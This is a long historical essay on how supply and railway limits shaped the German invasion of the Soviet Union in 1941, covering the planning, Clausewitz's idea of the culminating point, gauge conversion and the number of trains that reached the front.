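# The logistical culmination of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941

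## The campaign, the supply chain and the culminating point

Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, began on 22 June 1941. Adolf Hitler and the German generals expected to win within a few months. Their army won enormous battles and came within about 20 km of Moscow, but it stopped in the first days of December and then fell back under a Soviet counteroffensive. Supply is one of the chief explanations for the failure. The army moved away from its depots faster than trains, trucks and horses could supply it, and it grew weaker as the distance grew. The Prussian general Clausewitz described the general pattern in *On War* (1832) and used the term "culminating point" for the stage at which an advance has used up its superiority.

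### The campaign in outline

Germany committed 148 divisions and just over three million men, about three quarters of its field army, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, the opening chapter of the US Army's history of the campaign by Earl Ziemke and Magna Bauer. The force had 3,350 tanks, 600,000 motor vehicles and 625,000 horses. Finland and Romania also sent armies.

The Germans attacked in three army groups. Army Group North advanced from East Prussia through the Baltic states towards Leningrad. Army Group Centre, the strongest, assembled east of Warsaw and advanced towards Minsk, Smolensk and Moscow. Army Group South covered the front between the Pripyat Marshes and the Black Sea, and advanced towards Kiev and the river Dnepr. The historian Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, puts their objectives 1,000 to 1,500 km from the start lines. Moscow, at roughly 1,000 km, was among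 the nearer ones.

Only 34 of the 148 divisions (19 panzer and 15 motorised) had tanks or enough trucks to carry their infantry. Nearly all the rest walked, and horses pulled their guns and wagons. The army concentrated the fast divisions in four panzer groups, two of them with Army Group Centre. The panzer groups were to break through, drive deep and meet behind the Soviet armies, while the infantry marched up to close the encirclement and destroy the trapped forces. The method worked, but within weeks the marching infantry had fallen well behind the panzer groups, and the supply service had to support both.

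By 29 June the panzer groups and infantry of Army Group Centre had closed two large pockets, east of Bialystok and east of Minsk, which yielded more than 300,000 prisoners. According to *The Blitzkrieg*, the next chapter of the US Army history, Army Group Centre had advanced up to 460 km by the first days of July, Army Group North 290 km and Army Group South 190 km. On 3 July Franz Halder, chief of the German Army General Staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign had very likely been "won in less than fourteen days".

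Army Group Centre's panzer groups resumed their advance on 10 July and on 16 July took Smolensk, about two thirds of the way to Moscow. The Germans had cleared the pocket there by 5 August and counted another 300,000 prisoners, though Soviet accounts maintain that the two armies inside it escaped almost intact. Army Group Centre then made no further move on Moscow for eight weeks. For much of that time Hitler and the generals argued over whether to take Moscow, where the generals thought the Soviet command would commit its last forces, or Leningrad and Ukraine, which Hitler preferred. On 21 August Hitler ordered part of Army Group Centre to turn south. Its Second Panzer Group set off on 25 August and on 16 September met the First Panzer Group, coming up from the Dnepr, about 200 km east of Kiev. The encirclement was one of the largest in history. The Germans counted 665,000 prisoners, while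 Soviet figures imply that the main Soviet army group lost about 527,000 men in the battle.

Operation Typhoon, the offensive against Moscow, opened on 2 October. Within a week the Germans had surrounded six Soviet armies near Vyazma and were closing in on three more near Bryansk. Then the autumn rains turned the roads to mud. By the end of October Army Group Centre was practically at a standstill, with its centre about 55 km from the capital. The ground froze in the second week of November, and the last attack began on the 15th. *To Moscow*, the third chapter of the US Army history, recounts that a tank division stalled some 20 km north of the city at the end of the month.

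Soviet forces north-west of Moscow attacked on 5 December, and those in front of the city and to the south followed on the 6th. By 16 December they had advanced about 50 km on the northern side and 80 km on the southern, according to the chapter *The Counteroffensive*.

### From depot to gun

The supply of shells to an infantry division's guns began with a request from the troops. The US War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945) describes a system in which the troops report their needs to their regiment, the regiment to the division's supply officer, the division to its corps, and the corps to the army. The army then asks the authorities further back for what it cannot issue itself.

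The shells leave a depot in Germany or Poland by train. Soviet track has a wider gauge (the distance between the two rails) than German track, so unless railway engineers have already moved one rail inward, men must transfer the whole load to Soviet wagons. The train stops at the railhead, the last station where it can unload for the front.

From the railhead, the army's long-distance heavy truck columns (*Grosstransportraum*) carried the shells to an army dump, and trucks then took them on to the division's dump. WW2 Clash's *The Logistics That Support the Blitzkrieg* points out that the trucks had to carry their own fuel for the whole round trip, which is why planners wanted railheads as near the fighting as possible. Soviet roads were also poor, and only about 64,000 km of some 1.4 million km had a hard surface.

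Horse-drawn wagons carried supplies the short last stretch from the division's dump to the gun positions. The Red Army, which also relied on horses near the front, put its divisional exchange points about 15 km behind the line, a full day's round trip for the wagons, according to *The Logistics of the Combined-Arms Army* (2021). Its trucks could serve a base 75 to 105 km further back in the same time. German wagons can hardly have done much better than Soviet ones, so a division's dump had to move up almost as often as the division did.

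An advance puts most of the strain on the trucks. If the front moves 100 km and the railhead stays where it is, the trucks must drive an extra 100 km each way. A fleet's daily deliveries equal its total load divided by the number of days a round trip takes, so doubling the distance roughly halves deliveries, before counting the extra fuel the trucks burn and the breakdowns. The only lasting remedy is to bring the railhead forward. Each shell has to pass through every link in the supply chain, so spare trains don't help a battery whose trucks have broken down.

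Supply methods varied between formations. The logistics historian Davie (2024) cites Martin van Creveld's account, in which the infantry armies took their food from the countryside and received ammunition and fuel by rail, while the heavy truck columns supplied the panzer groups. Davie objects to scholars who assume that every army is supplied by convoys from distant depots. The objection is useful here because the chain of train, truck and cart describes the system only in outline, and units often had to improvise around it.

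### Clausewitz's argument

Clausewitz left the seventh book of *On War*, on the attack, as a set of sketches. Its chapter on the decreasing force of the attack mostly lists the ways an attacking army loses strength: occupying the country it takes, guarding the roads behind it, battle and sickness, distance from its depots and reinforcements, sieges, slackening effort, and the desertion of allies. The reasoning is in a longer essay at the end of the same book, on the culminating point of victory.

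Distance is a major cause of culmination. The attacker moves away from its sources of men and goods while the defender falls back towards its own, so the attacker takes longer to replace the same loss. Clausewitz compares the advancing army to a lamp whose oil sinks ever further from the flame. Captured provinces can supply some of what the army needs, but other things must come from home, "men in particular". The line of communication is also exposed on both sides and lengthens as the army advances. Once it is long and thinly held, enemies who would never have attacked a short, well-guarded line may be tempted to attack it.

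The attacker also gains in several ways. The defeated side usually loses more men, and it loses depots, bridges and whole provinces with their recruits and factories. The attacker can supply itself from the defender's resources. The defender's government may lose control, its allies may leave it and its soldiers may lose heart. If the defender loses strength faster than the attacker, the attack becomes relatively stronger as it goes on. Clausewitz thought this was rare, and he warned in particular against counting on captured territory, because its loss weakens the defender's army at the front only slowly.

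By the autumn of 1941, four months of war had cut Soviet capacity in coal, iron, steel and aluminium by between 58 and 68 per cent, according to *The Blitzkrieg*. Yet the Soviet Union still had 4.2 million men in the field on 1 December. Some effects of the invasion that could have helped Germany helped the Soviet Union instead. Clausewitz allowed that a first defeat may stun a country or rouse it. The invasion roused the Soviet Union, which had already called up 5.3 million reservists by 1 July.

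An attacker need not stop as soon as its strength begins to fall. Clausewitz treated superiority as a means, and a commander may rightly use up the last of it if the enemy collapses first. Germany bet on such a collapse. Most attacks instead reach a culminating point, at which the remaining forces are just sufficient to hold what they have taken and wait for peace. Beyond it, the attacker no longer has the strength to sustain the attack and is at risk from a counterblow. Troops may keep marching for a while, but they use up the strength they would need to defend themselves.

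An attacker who halts deep in hostile country usually loses most of the advantages of defence. This answers an objection Clausewitz raises, that an army strong enough to attack should afterwards be more than strong enough to defend, because defence is the stronger form of war. A defender normally has four advantages: the use of the ground, a theatre of war prepared in advance, the support of the people and the freedom to wait. The halted attacker can still use the ground, but he usually has no prepared theatre, the people oppose him and he has little freedom to wait.

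The German position before Moscow fits this closely. Megargee describes troops on poor defensive ground, without fortifications or winter quarters. According to a Soviet history quoted in *To Moscow*, the best moment for a counteroffensive is when the enemy has had to stop but has not yet regrouped, found reserves or prepared a defensive line. That history was written after the war and may make the timing look more deliberate than it was. The chief of staff of the Soviet forces in front of Moscow later wrote that the main aim had been to break up the German attack and keep the enemy from digging in near the capital.

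A competent command can pass the culminating point partly because superiority depends on the strength of both armies, and a commander can count only his own. Clausewitz says the general has to guess whether the enemy will collapse or fight back harder. The German staff repeatedly underestimated Soviet strength. It had reckoned with about 200 Soviet divisions at the outset, but on 11 August Halder noted that it had counted 360. In mid-November it estimated 160 divisions and 40 brigades, while the true figures two weeks later were 279 and 93.

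Momentum also keeps an army advancing. Once the army and its leaders are set on an objective, they are slow to feel the reasons for stopping. Clausewitz compares this to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop.

### Shortage, culmination and defeat

An army can run out of supplies, become unable to advance or be defeated, and any one of these can happen without the others. Accounts of the German campaign against the Soviet Union in 1941 often conflate the three.

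A shortage is a lack of something at a particular place, and a pause can cure it if the trains catch up. By late July the German armies were complaining of shortages of fuel and ammunition, but they had yet to win two of their greatest victories. An army can also be short of goods that exist elsewhere. Megargee writes that in December winter clothing and reserves of fuel and ammunition were sitting in depots in Poland, and the army had no means of bringing them forward.

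Culmination depends on the balance between the two sides, and supply is only one of the things that affect it. By 1 November the Germans had lost 686,000 men, a fifth of all those they had sent, and the army high command rated its 136 divisions on the eastern front as equal to 83 at full strength. More shells would not have replaced the men. A halt alone does not prove culmination, since mud stopped Army Group Centre in October and it advanced again when the ground froze. Historians disagree about the date because an army can gain ground after its culminating point. Stahel, in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany’s Defeat in the East*, puts the failure of the offensive as early as mid-August.

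Rostov, at the southern end of the front, is a small example of how an army can keep advancing after its strength has run down. Weeks before the final push, the commander of a panzer corps near the city had reported that his two divisions were worn out and at a half to two thirds of their normal strength. One of them still took Rostov on 21 November. The commander of the panzer army ordered a withdrawal the next day, but had to cancel it because the commander in chief of the German army wanted the city held, partly for political reasons. By 28 November the corps faced 21 Soviet divisions, and the Germans gave up Rostov and withdrew about 70 km.

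Clausewitz held that an attacker who stops in time may keep the conquered ground until peace comes, so culmination need not lead to defeat, whether in a battle, a campaign or a war. In December 1941 the Germans lost the battle for Moscow and with it any chance of winning in one season, the only kind of victory they had planned for, but their army survived. Stalin widened the counteroffensive from Army Group Centre to the whole front, which spread the Soviet forces too thin to destroy any one part of the German line. The attacks gradually stopped in the spring mud, with the Germans still deep inside the Soviet Union and Hitler preparing another offensive for 1942.

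## How the German army planned to supply the invasion

The German staff expected to fight two decisive battles in the Soviet Union, one close to the border and one around Smolensk. Trucks would supply the first from depots in occupied Poland. Trains would then stock new depots about 400 km inside Soviet territory, and the trucks would move up and supply the second battle from there. The calculations were sound only for a short campaign in which little went wrong, and several officers pointed out weaknesses in the plan before the invasion began.

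### Two battles and a supply district

German armies had long planned around one quick victory. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017) describes how, between 1866 and 1914, trains took the troops to the border and the troops then marched up to 500 km around the enemy's flank. They could go more than three weeks without regular supply because they carried concentrated food and requisitioned the rest from towns. The supply service caught up after the battle. In France in 1940, trucks supplied the army from depots on the border, and the fighting ended before the railway engineers had the captured lines working again.

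General Erich Marcks, who wrote the army's first full plan for the campaign in August 1940, doubted that a single operation could beat the Red Army in a country as large as the Soviet Union. According to the US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), Marcks allowed the infantry three weeks to cover the first 400 km, and another two to four weeks to get through the 100 to 200 km of forests and rivers beyond.

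The supply plan divided the ground in much the same way. While the heavy truck columns carried supplies from the border to the troops fighting the first battle, railway engineers would restore a double-track line behind each army group, able to carry at least 24 trains a day in each direction. The army would use these lines to move its depots forward from the border into supply districts (*Versorgungsbezirke*). Army Group Centre's district would be at Minsk.

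Trucks would supply the battle around Smolensk from Minsk, a distance that *The Influence of Railways* puts at 400 km. The article estimates that trucks could support the army only up to 300 km from a depot. The straight-line distance from Minsk to Smolensk is roughly 300 km, so even by that shorter measure the trucks would be at the limit of their range when they arrived.

The plan required the army to enlarge its long-distance truck fleet from 19,000 to 60,000 tonnes of carrying capacity. It took heavy civilian trucks and trailers, mostly from the Reichsbahn (the German state railway), its haulage company Schenker and the Nazi party's motor corps.

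The army's operation order of February 1941 directed Army Group Centre to encircle the Soviet forces between the border and Minsk, after which its two panzer groups were to converge on Smolensk. According to Megargee, the generals expected the campaign to take eleven to fourteen weeks, including a three-week pause in the middle to replenish the troops. The pause would also give the railways time to stock the supply districts.

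Plans for the advance beyond Smolensk were much less definite. Marcks had considered two possibilities for the last 400 km to Moscow. If the Red Army was already beaten, a few panzer or motorised divisions could take Moscow and Leningrad in a week or two, provided enough tanks and trucks were still running. If the Red Army could still put up organised resistance, the advance would have to wait for supplies, and this phase might take three to six weeks. He expected motorised troops, and infantry travelling by train, to then pursue the enemy for up to 800 km, towards the Volga and the Northern Dvina. He estimated that the whole campaign would take between nine and seventeen weeks.

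The supply plan described in *The Influence of Railways* has no further supply district between Smolensk and Moscow. Hitler and the army also had not settled when the advance on Moscow would start. Hitler's Directive 21, signed on 18 December 1940, put the capture of Leningrad first and allowed a simultaneous drive on Moscow only if Soviet resistance collapsed unexpectedly fast.

### The Otto Programme

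Hitler at first wanted to attack in the autumn of 1940. Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, talked him out of it, partly by showing that the roads and railways of occupied Poland could not support the build-up of such a large army. To fix this, the Germans rushed to expand the lines leading east under the Otto Programme.

Bakunowicz's *Ostbahn* (2001), a history of the railway in German-occupied central Poland, traces the programme to an army order of 9 August 1940, which set a deadline of 10 May 1941. Other accounts put the start of work as early as April 1940 or as late as October. About 30,000 workers took part, and the army gave up 300,000 tonnes of its own steel allocation. *The Influence of Railways* estimates that the work raised the capacity of the eastbound lines from 198 train pairs a day to 396 at the border, and to 468 at the Vistula further west.

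Feldgrau's *Deutsche Reichsbahn*, an online history of the state railway, gives lower figures, with eastbound trains rising from 84 a day in 1939 to 220 in June 1941. Its figures may cover fewer lines, since the higher figures put the capacity of the routes through central Poland alone at 228. It also dates completion to 15 June, a week before the invasion.

In January 1941 the army asked for 130 trains a day through central Poland and got 80, but it still assembled the invasion force successfully. Bakunowicz counts 11,784 trains for the formations that gathered in central Poland, or 33,800 including preparatory traffic. The president of the railway there later thought that the army had not used all the capacity the programme had created.

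The railways in eastern Poland, which the Soviet Union had occupied in 1939, could carry only about half as much as those on the German side of the border. This was partly because the Poles had torn up the tsarist double-track lines for 70 km behind their frontier between the wars, to obstruct a Soviet attack. In 1941 the main line to Minsk could take about 30 trains a day, and Soviet planners hoped to reach 48 by 1942. The German plan called for 24 trains a day on this line, four fifths of its peacetime capacity, although the retreating Soviet forces would have every reason to wreck the track. Germany had built up capacity for 396 train pairs a day as far as the border and planned on 72 beyond it.

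### The daily tonnage

The army needed about 32,000 tonnes of supplies a day, by the reckoning in *The Influence of Railways*, for 102 infantry and 33 motorised divisions. That is about 240 tonnes per division. A German military train carried 450 tonnes of cargo, so the planned deliveries were:

3 army groups × 24 trains × 450 tonnes = 32,400 tonnes a day

Planned deliveries matched needs to within one trainload. But the 32,000 tonnes covered only fuel, ammunition and limited food and fodder, because the army planned to take most of its food from occupied land. It included no replacement men, horses or equipment for an army of three million. An infantry division needed 70 trains to move, and a panzer division needed 90. To bring up one fresh infantry division by rail, an army group would have to give up almost three days of supplies.

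By the same calculation, 24 trains a day would exactly meet consumption and add nothing to the depots' stocks. This is why the three-week pause mattered so much. If an army group at rest used half its normal supplies (an illustration, not a German planning figure), twelve trains a day would be surplus. In 21 days they would bring up about 113,000 tonnes, or ten and a half days' supply at the full rate. This would happen only if the railway was already running at full capacity when the pause began and the Red Army did not attack during it.

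Later in the war, an army group needed 75 trains a day in normal conditions and more than 100 in heavy fighting. Those totals probably include traffic that the 1941 plan left out. They indicate how much an army at war needs from its railway besides fuel and ammunition, but they do not prove that the plan's estimate for those two supplies was too low by a factor of three.

Such estimates can easily be far too high or too low. American analysts estimated German consumption by adding up the needs of each type of division. The CIA's *Eastern Front Turning Point* compared their results with Halder's diary and found them 400 to 500 per cent too high.

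### Wagner and Gercke

Two officers divided control of the supply line, and neither commanded the other. Major General Eduard Wagner, the army's chief of supply, was responsible for everything from the railhead forward. Major General Rudolf Gercke, the chief of transport in the armed forces high command, controlled rail transport for the army, navy and air force. The railway engineers who repaired captured track belonged to the army's engineer branch. Bakunowicz describes Gercke as also being chief of transport for the army high command, which would have made the formal division less sharp, but Wagner's depots still depended on Gercke's trains.

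Wagner had no authority over the men who repaired and ran the railways. This had hardly mattered in France, where the railways' main job ended when the troops reached the border and Wagner's trucks carried supplies from there. But the plan for the Soviet Union depended on close cooperation, because Wagner could not supply the second battle unless the railways had first filled his depots at Minsk.

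The route also involved more organisations than before. After friction with the transport ministry during the French campaign, Gercke formed his own operating units in March 1941, one for each army group, from drafted railwaymen under military officers. These units would work only in a zone about 200 km deep behind the front. Further back, the ministry would run the captured lines with Reichsbahn staff, through offices it set up only in July 1941, after the invasion had begun. A train from Germany would pass from the Reichsbahn to the railway of occupied Poland, then to the ministry's new offices, then to Gercke's field units, before Wagner's men unloaded it.

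None of these people knew much about the railways they were going to take over. When army planners asked the Reichsbahn's liaison office about the Soviet network in 1940, it had no information to give them because nobody had told it that the Soviet Union was a target. Some information was available, although the planners did not get it from the office. The leading German railway journal had published articles on Soviet lines for years, and by December 1939 a German translation of a Polish study of how they would perform in a war was circulating in Berlin. In September 1940 the army proposed long-range flights to photograph Soviet communications. Hitler refused for fear of provoking a war too early, and Bakunowicz writes that the air force began such flights only two weeks before the attack.

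It is uncertain whether the Germans planned to convert Soviet railway track to their own gauge. Marcks wrote in August 1940 that all track beyond the former Polish border would have to be converted, and in February 1941 Halder told Hitler that trucks would carry the initial burden because the Soviet lines needed conversion. But Bakunowicz holds that the high command did not plan to convert the track, because it expected to capture enough Soviet locomotives and wagons, and that Gercke ordered the conversion only in the first week of July. The army staff may have planned for conversion while the transport staff counted on captured trains, which would fit how little contact the two had.

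### What the planners were warned of

The army's own studies contained many doubts. Its strategic survey of October 1940 described several of the problems as having no fully satisfactory solution. Germany could send 145 divisions against about 170 Soviet ones in the west, and they had to advance 800 to 1,000 km between May and October, before the mud and the winter. General Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, told Marcks that taking the city would not decide the war, because the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals.

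General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, tested the plan in a three-part war game on 29 November, 3 December and 7 December 1940. The last part dealt with the advance beyond the line from Kiev through Minsk to Lake Peipus. European Russia widens towards the east, and the players found that the German army would hardly be strong enough to spread out across it if the Red Army could still resist. Paulus reported this to Halder, who had already presented the plan to Hitler and received his approval on 5 December. The chiefs of staff of the army groups and armies met on 13 and 14 December to discuss the remaining problems and concluded that the Soviet Union would be defeated in eight to ten weeks.

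Wagner held supply exercises in December and January, and more at army headquarters in March. They covered the depots in the assembly areas and how to set up bases during the advance. According to the Department of the Army, he also worked on a supply plan to accompany the strategic survey. The staff worked hard on how to support the campaign it expected but had little ready for a longer one.

The most concrete warnings concerned fuel and rubber. According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, General Georg Thomas, the economic expert of the armed forces high command, told a conference called by Halder on 28 January 1941 that the army had only about half the tyres it needed and fuel for about two months of combat. The generals expected to win in eleven to fourteen weeks, including a three-week pause, which meant eight to eleven weeks of fighting. The fuel would run out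 at about the time they expected to win, or somewhat before. Halder noted in his diary that the purpose of the campaign was "not clear" and that it would not much improve Germany's economic position.

Hitler heard few forceful warnings about supply. At the beginning of February he assured Field Marshal von Bock, the commander of Army Group Centre, that German war production was "equal to any demand". Halder briefed Hitler on 3 February, but he mentioned supply difficulties only briefly and concentrated on the remedies. The army would form long-distance truck units, share transport with the air force so that no vehicle stood idle, set up bases in Poland and Romania, and bring in supplies by sea once it had the Baltic ports.

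Thomas learned from Keitel that economic objections would not sway Hitler, and he began to soften his conclusions. His report of 13 February promised that Germany's supply of food and raw materials would improve in the first months if the Germans stopped the Soviets from destroying their stocks, took the Caucasus oilfields intact and solved the transport problem. In a longer war, the benefits would depend on transport and the cooperation of the civilian population. According to the Department of the Army, Hitler acknowledged the study's value but made no basic change to his plans.

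Evidence of the generals' doubts may be unreliable. Ruppelt (2017), in *The Crucial Role of the Operational Artist*, warns that German generals used their post-war writings for an American audience to blame Hitler entirely. The US Army history draws partly on such writings, including Halder's, and Megargee notes that Halder heavily edited his diary after the war. The generals' actions are more reliable evidence than their recollections. Whatever Halder thought privately in January, he presented the plan to Hitler as workable, and the staff's forecast of eight to ten weeks was shorter than all but the most optimistic version of Marcks's timetable.

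### The Red Army west of the rivers

A plan with so little in reserve was reasonable only if most of the fighting took place early and close to the border. Marcks argued that it would. The Russians had avoided battle in 1812 by retreating, but he reasoned that a modern army of 100 divisions could not abandon its sources of supply and would have to make a stand somewhere in the west. The October survey was less definite about whether the Red Army would fight at the border or fall back, but it assumed that the Soviet command would not willingly retreat behind the Dvina and Dnepr rivers, because that would leave its industrial centres unprotected.

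Hitler also made it an aim of the campaign to stop the Russians from withdrawing intact or taking up new positions further back. Halder's *Memorandum on meeting with Hitler on "the planned operation in the East"* (1940) records that Hitler insisted on this when he met the army's leaders on 5 December 1940, and that he thought 130 to 140 divisions would be enough for the entire operation.

The supply plan reached about as far east as the generals expected serious resistance to last. Smolensk lies a little east of the line where the Dvina and the Dnepr come closest together. If the Germans could destroy the Soviet armies west of the two rivers, the thin supply arrangements beyond Smolensk would hardly matter. German intelligence believed that the Soviet Union had no strategic reserves to replace those armies, so the remaining task would mostly be to occupy territory, which uses far less ammunition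 than fighting.

Field Marshal von Brauchitsch, the commander in chief of the army, told the army group commanders on 31 January 1941 that his plans assumed the Soviets would make a stand west of the Dvina and Dnepr. When one of the commanders later asked Halder whether any facts supported this, Halder replied, "It might easily turn out different."

The staff had also underestimated the size of the Red Army, believing it had two million men when by the start of the invasion it had more than five million. Megargee points out that German intelligence also overestimated the number of Soviet units in the western border districts by 30 to 50 per cent. Together, these errors meant that the Germans could win every battle west of the rivers and still destroy a much smaller share of the Red Army than the supply plan required.

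## Railways: changing the gauge and running the trains

The supply plan called for a railway behind each army group that could carry 24 trains a day, or 72 in all. German railway engineers narrowed the captured track quickly, and by the end of July trains were unloading about 120 km short of Smolensk. But in late July the three army groups together received only 30 to 40 trains a day. The railways were short of engines, water, signals, telephones and trained staff, and in the winter most of the German engines broke down. Historians disagree about whether the difference in gauge or these shortages did more harm.

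### Moving one rail

German rails were 1,435 mm apart and Soviet rails 1,524 mm, or five feet. According to *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, an American engineer chose the Russian width in 1843 for the line between St Petersburg and Moscow because five feet was then in fashion. Narrowing the Soviet track let German trains run straight through onto it, but Soviet wagons were too big for German lines and could not run on into Germany even with altered wheels.

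Narrowing plain track is simple. Iron spikes hold the rails to wooden sleepers, so a gang can pull out the spikes along one rail, push that rail 89 mm towards the other and hammer the spikes back in. The existing sleepers are long enough for the narrower track, whereas widening it might require longer ones.

Points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another, take longer to convert. Their rails meet and cross at exact distances, so the gang has to rebuild each set or lay a new one. In the Riga district alone, the Germans eventually converted 7,500 km of track and installed 5,180 sets of points, about one for every 1.5 km, according to a German railway history that Der Alte Fritz translated for an online forum (*German Railways in the East*, 2014).

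Wrecked bridges could take even longer to repair, and they stopped trains of either gauge. According to Feldgrau, Soviet double-track lines crossed rivers on two separate single-track bridges, 50 to 100 yards apart. Engineers could reopen a line by rebuilding one of them, but trains in both directions then had to share it. Many bridges were temporary structures from the First World War, too weak for heavy German trains.

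Halder noted in March 1941 that a railway battalion could convert about 20 km a day. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* estimates that a battalion had 200 working men, so each kilometre would take about ten man-days.

Railways in the American South had shown how quickly a gauge could be changed. On 31 May 1886 they stopped their trains and began narrowing their track from five feet to four feet nine inches, and they finished in 36 hours. *The Influence of Railways* puts the length of track converted at 18,500 km, while the economic historian Gross gives 13,000 miles (about 20,900 km).

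They managed this by doing much of the work beforehand. Crews usually pulled two of every three spikes on the inner side of the rail in advance, according to Chest of Books' engineering account, *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2*. They also drove new spikes three inches further in, at least at every third position. On the day, they only had to pull the remaining spikes, push the rail against the new ones and fasten it. On the line from Atlanta to Chattanooga, more than 400 men did this in sections, according to *The Night the Railroad Moved*, and the company already had hundreds of altered wagons waiting. The depots, signals and stationmasters were all still in place when traffic resumed.

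After Germany captured Poland in 1915, German engineers converted 6,000 km of Russian track within months. They worked much faster in 1941. On 8 August the general in charge of the railway engineers reported that his men had converted 16,148 km of track, 4,414 km of it behind Army Group Centre. That is about 340 km a day since the invasion began, or the work of 17 battalions at Halder's rate. The total counts double-track lines twice and may include sidings. The engineers had less to do in the Baltic states, because the Soviets had not yet converted most of the lines there to their own gauge.

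Maps in Army Group Centre's files show the progress of the main line from Brest. On 3 July German-gauge trains could reach Baranovichi, about 200 km beyond the border, and Soviet-gauge trains could continue to Minsk. By 31 July trains were unloading at Orsha, some 550 km from the border. By 28 August German-gauge trains were unloading at Smolensk, six weeks after the panzer troops entered the city. A second line, still on the Soviet gauge, ran through Lida to Polotsk and later to Vitebsk.

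The CIA article casts doubt on such a fast conversion because Halder's diary mentions only one line as complete in the German gauge, a route through Ukraine to Romania, and still refers on 5 December to the "gradual elimination of the broad gauge". But the maps show both gauges in use side by side, so the Germans could have converted thousands of kilometres by August and still have had Soviet-gauge lines in December. The engineers' report and the maps are also better evidence than an omission from Halder's diary.

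### What a line can carry

Railways divide a line into blocks and allow only one train into a block at a time. On single track, trains going in opposite directions pass each other at sidings between the blocks. A train pair (one train each way) therefore uses every block twice. If a train takes *t* hours to clear the slowest block, including the time the staff need to let the next one in, the line's daily capacity is:

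single track: 24 ÷ 2*t* train pairs

double track: 24 ÷ *t* train pairs

The Germans rated restored military lines at 12 pairs on single track and 24 on double. Both ratings correspond to a *t* of one hour. If, for example, the longest block is 20 km and trains run at 25 km/h, a train takes 48 minutes to cross it, which leaves the staff 12 minutes to confirm by telephone that the block is clear and start the next train. A new siding and signal post halfway would cut *t* to 36 minutes and raise a single-track line from 12 pairs to 20. The line would stay at 12 pairs if another block still took an hour.

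Germany's own double-track lines could carry 72 or 144 pairs of trains a day, or one train in each direction every 20 or 10 minutes. Short blocks, many sidings and elaborate signals made this possible. The signals were also necessary because German trains ran at different speeds, and slow trains had to pull into sidings to let fast ones pass. Soviet railways ran nearly all trains at about 25 km/h, so few had to overtake. They could run a dense service with primitive signals, and in the fighting around Stalingrad in 1942 they sometimes used soldiers with flags to signal trains.

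Steam engines were a second limit. A train might cross a whole country, but each engine worked only the 80 km or so between its home depot and the next, then returned. The depots supplied coal, water, sand and grease, and had repair shops and a turntable or triangle of track for turning engines round. At night they kept about three quarters of the engines under cover.

Extra engines at one depot do not help if the next depot has none to spare. Smolensk is about 675 km from Brest, or eight to nine stretches of 80 km. If each engine makes one return trip a day (again an illustrative figure), 24 train pairs a day need 24 engines on each stretch, or about 200 in total. The 1,070 km from the border to Moscow would need about 320. For every 80 km the armies advanced, the railway would need another 24 engines to deliver the same number of trains.

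Engines also needed water and coal. A German engine pulling a military train could go at most 60 to 70 km before it needed water, according to the railway history that Der Alte Fritz translated. When the Germans rebuilt the lines in 1942, they specified a main water station with spare pumps at that interval and a smaller station in between. On one line in Ukraine, the water in each of the 11 towers needed its own additive to keep scale out of the boilers. Soviet coal was poor, so the railways brought in good coal from Germany, which took up trains that could have served the army. In April 1942, 21 of the 105 trains a day behind Army Group South carried supplies for the railway.

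A line can also carry no more than its junctions and railheads can handle. Two lines that each carry 24 trains a day can deliver 48 only if the junction where they meet can take that many. At a railhead with three sidings, crews who need three hours to unload a train can clear 24 trains a day, but if they need twelve hours they can clear only six. The rest wait and block the line, and their wagons cannot go back for another load. Weapons and Warfare describes such delays behind Army Group North, where supply trains were supposed to unload within three hours at the point where the gauge changed.

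Army Group Centre's transport officer did not realise until August 1941 that he could reach his target of 24 trains a day only if trains were unloaded soon after they arrived. Hermann Haupt, the engineer who ran the Union's military railways in the American Civil War, had dealt with the same problem in 1862. He ordered that no officer of any rank could hold up a train, and that an engine had to leave on time even if the men had not finished unloading its wagons.

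### Fast lines or strong lines

On 3 August Halder identified a conflict in the railway engineers' work. They did not have enough men to build weak lines quickly, keeping close behind the armies, and also build strong lines that would let Wagner, the chief of supply, stock his supply districts.

In practice the railway troops built weak lines quickly. To keep within seven days of the advancing troops, they changed the gauge, made basic repairs to the bridges and moved on, leaving the signals, telephones and engine depots to the railway operating units behind them. The advance made their work harder because the panzer divisions had followed the roads, as Weapons and Warfare points out, and often left the railway lines in Soviet hands.

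There was good reason to hurry, since a closer railhead shortened every truck journey, but the army's own planning figures suggest that by the end of July it needed more trains more urgently. The planners reckoned that the long-distance trucks could do nine million tonne-kilometres a day, enough to move 30,000 tonnes 300 km. Forty trains brought at most 18,000 tonnes. The trucks could in theory have carried all of that 500 km, or 250 km if they managed only half the planned work. Orsha was much closer to Army Group Centre's front than that. The figures are only a rough guide, because they leave out mud, traffic jams and the uneven spread of trucks between the army groups.

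The units that were supposed to complete the lines were small and new. The Transport Ministry's office for the central sector opened at Brest with 60 men. It had no telephones, route maps, timetables or list of stations, and it had to send engines out for several days in each direction to find out where the lines went. In September the SS shot the office's entire printing staff during a massacre of Jews.

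Staff were still scarce at the end of the year. On 4 December Halder complained that the railways had ten men per kilometre instead of the sixteen they needed, and that only one of the ten was German. Most of the others must have been local. In the north, according to Feldgrau, Estonian and Latvian railwaymen did much to keep the trains running, partly because they did not want the Soviets to return.

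The army tried to improve control by enlarging its transport headquarters for the east. In September it added an operating office under Joseph Müller, an experienced railway manager. But it did not hand the railways over to the Transport Ministry until the following January.

### The trains that arrived

Halder's diary gives the best running count of trains. Towards the end of July, only 30 to 40 a day were reaching the three army groups combined. On 7 August he noted that the number had to rise to 58. By 11 September the average was 59, of which 29 went to Army Group Centre. He then stopped tabulating arrivals until the last advance on Moscow.

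Arrivals were about half the planned 72 trains a day in late July and 82 per cent of it in September. The tonnage is less certain. At the standard load of 450 tonnes, September's 59 trains a day would have brought about 26,500 tonnes. But on 1 July Halder had equated 9,000 cubic metres of fuel with 22 trains, which is about 335 tonnes a train according to the CIA article. At that load, the daily total would have been just under 20,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly 32,000 the army had planned to use.

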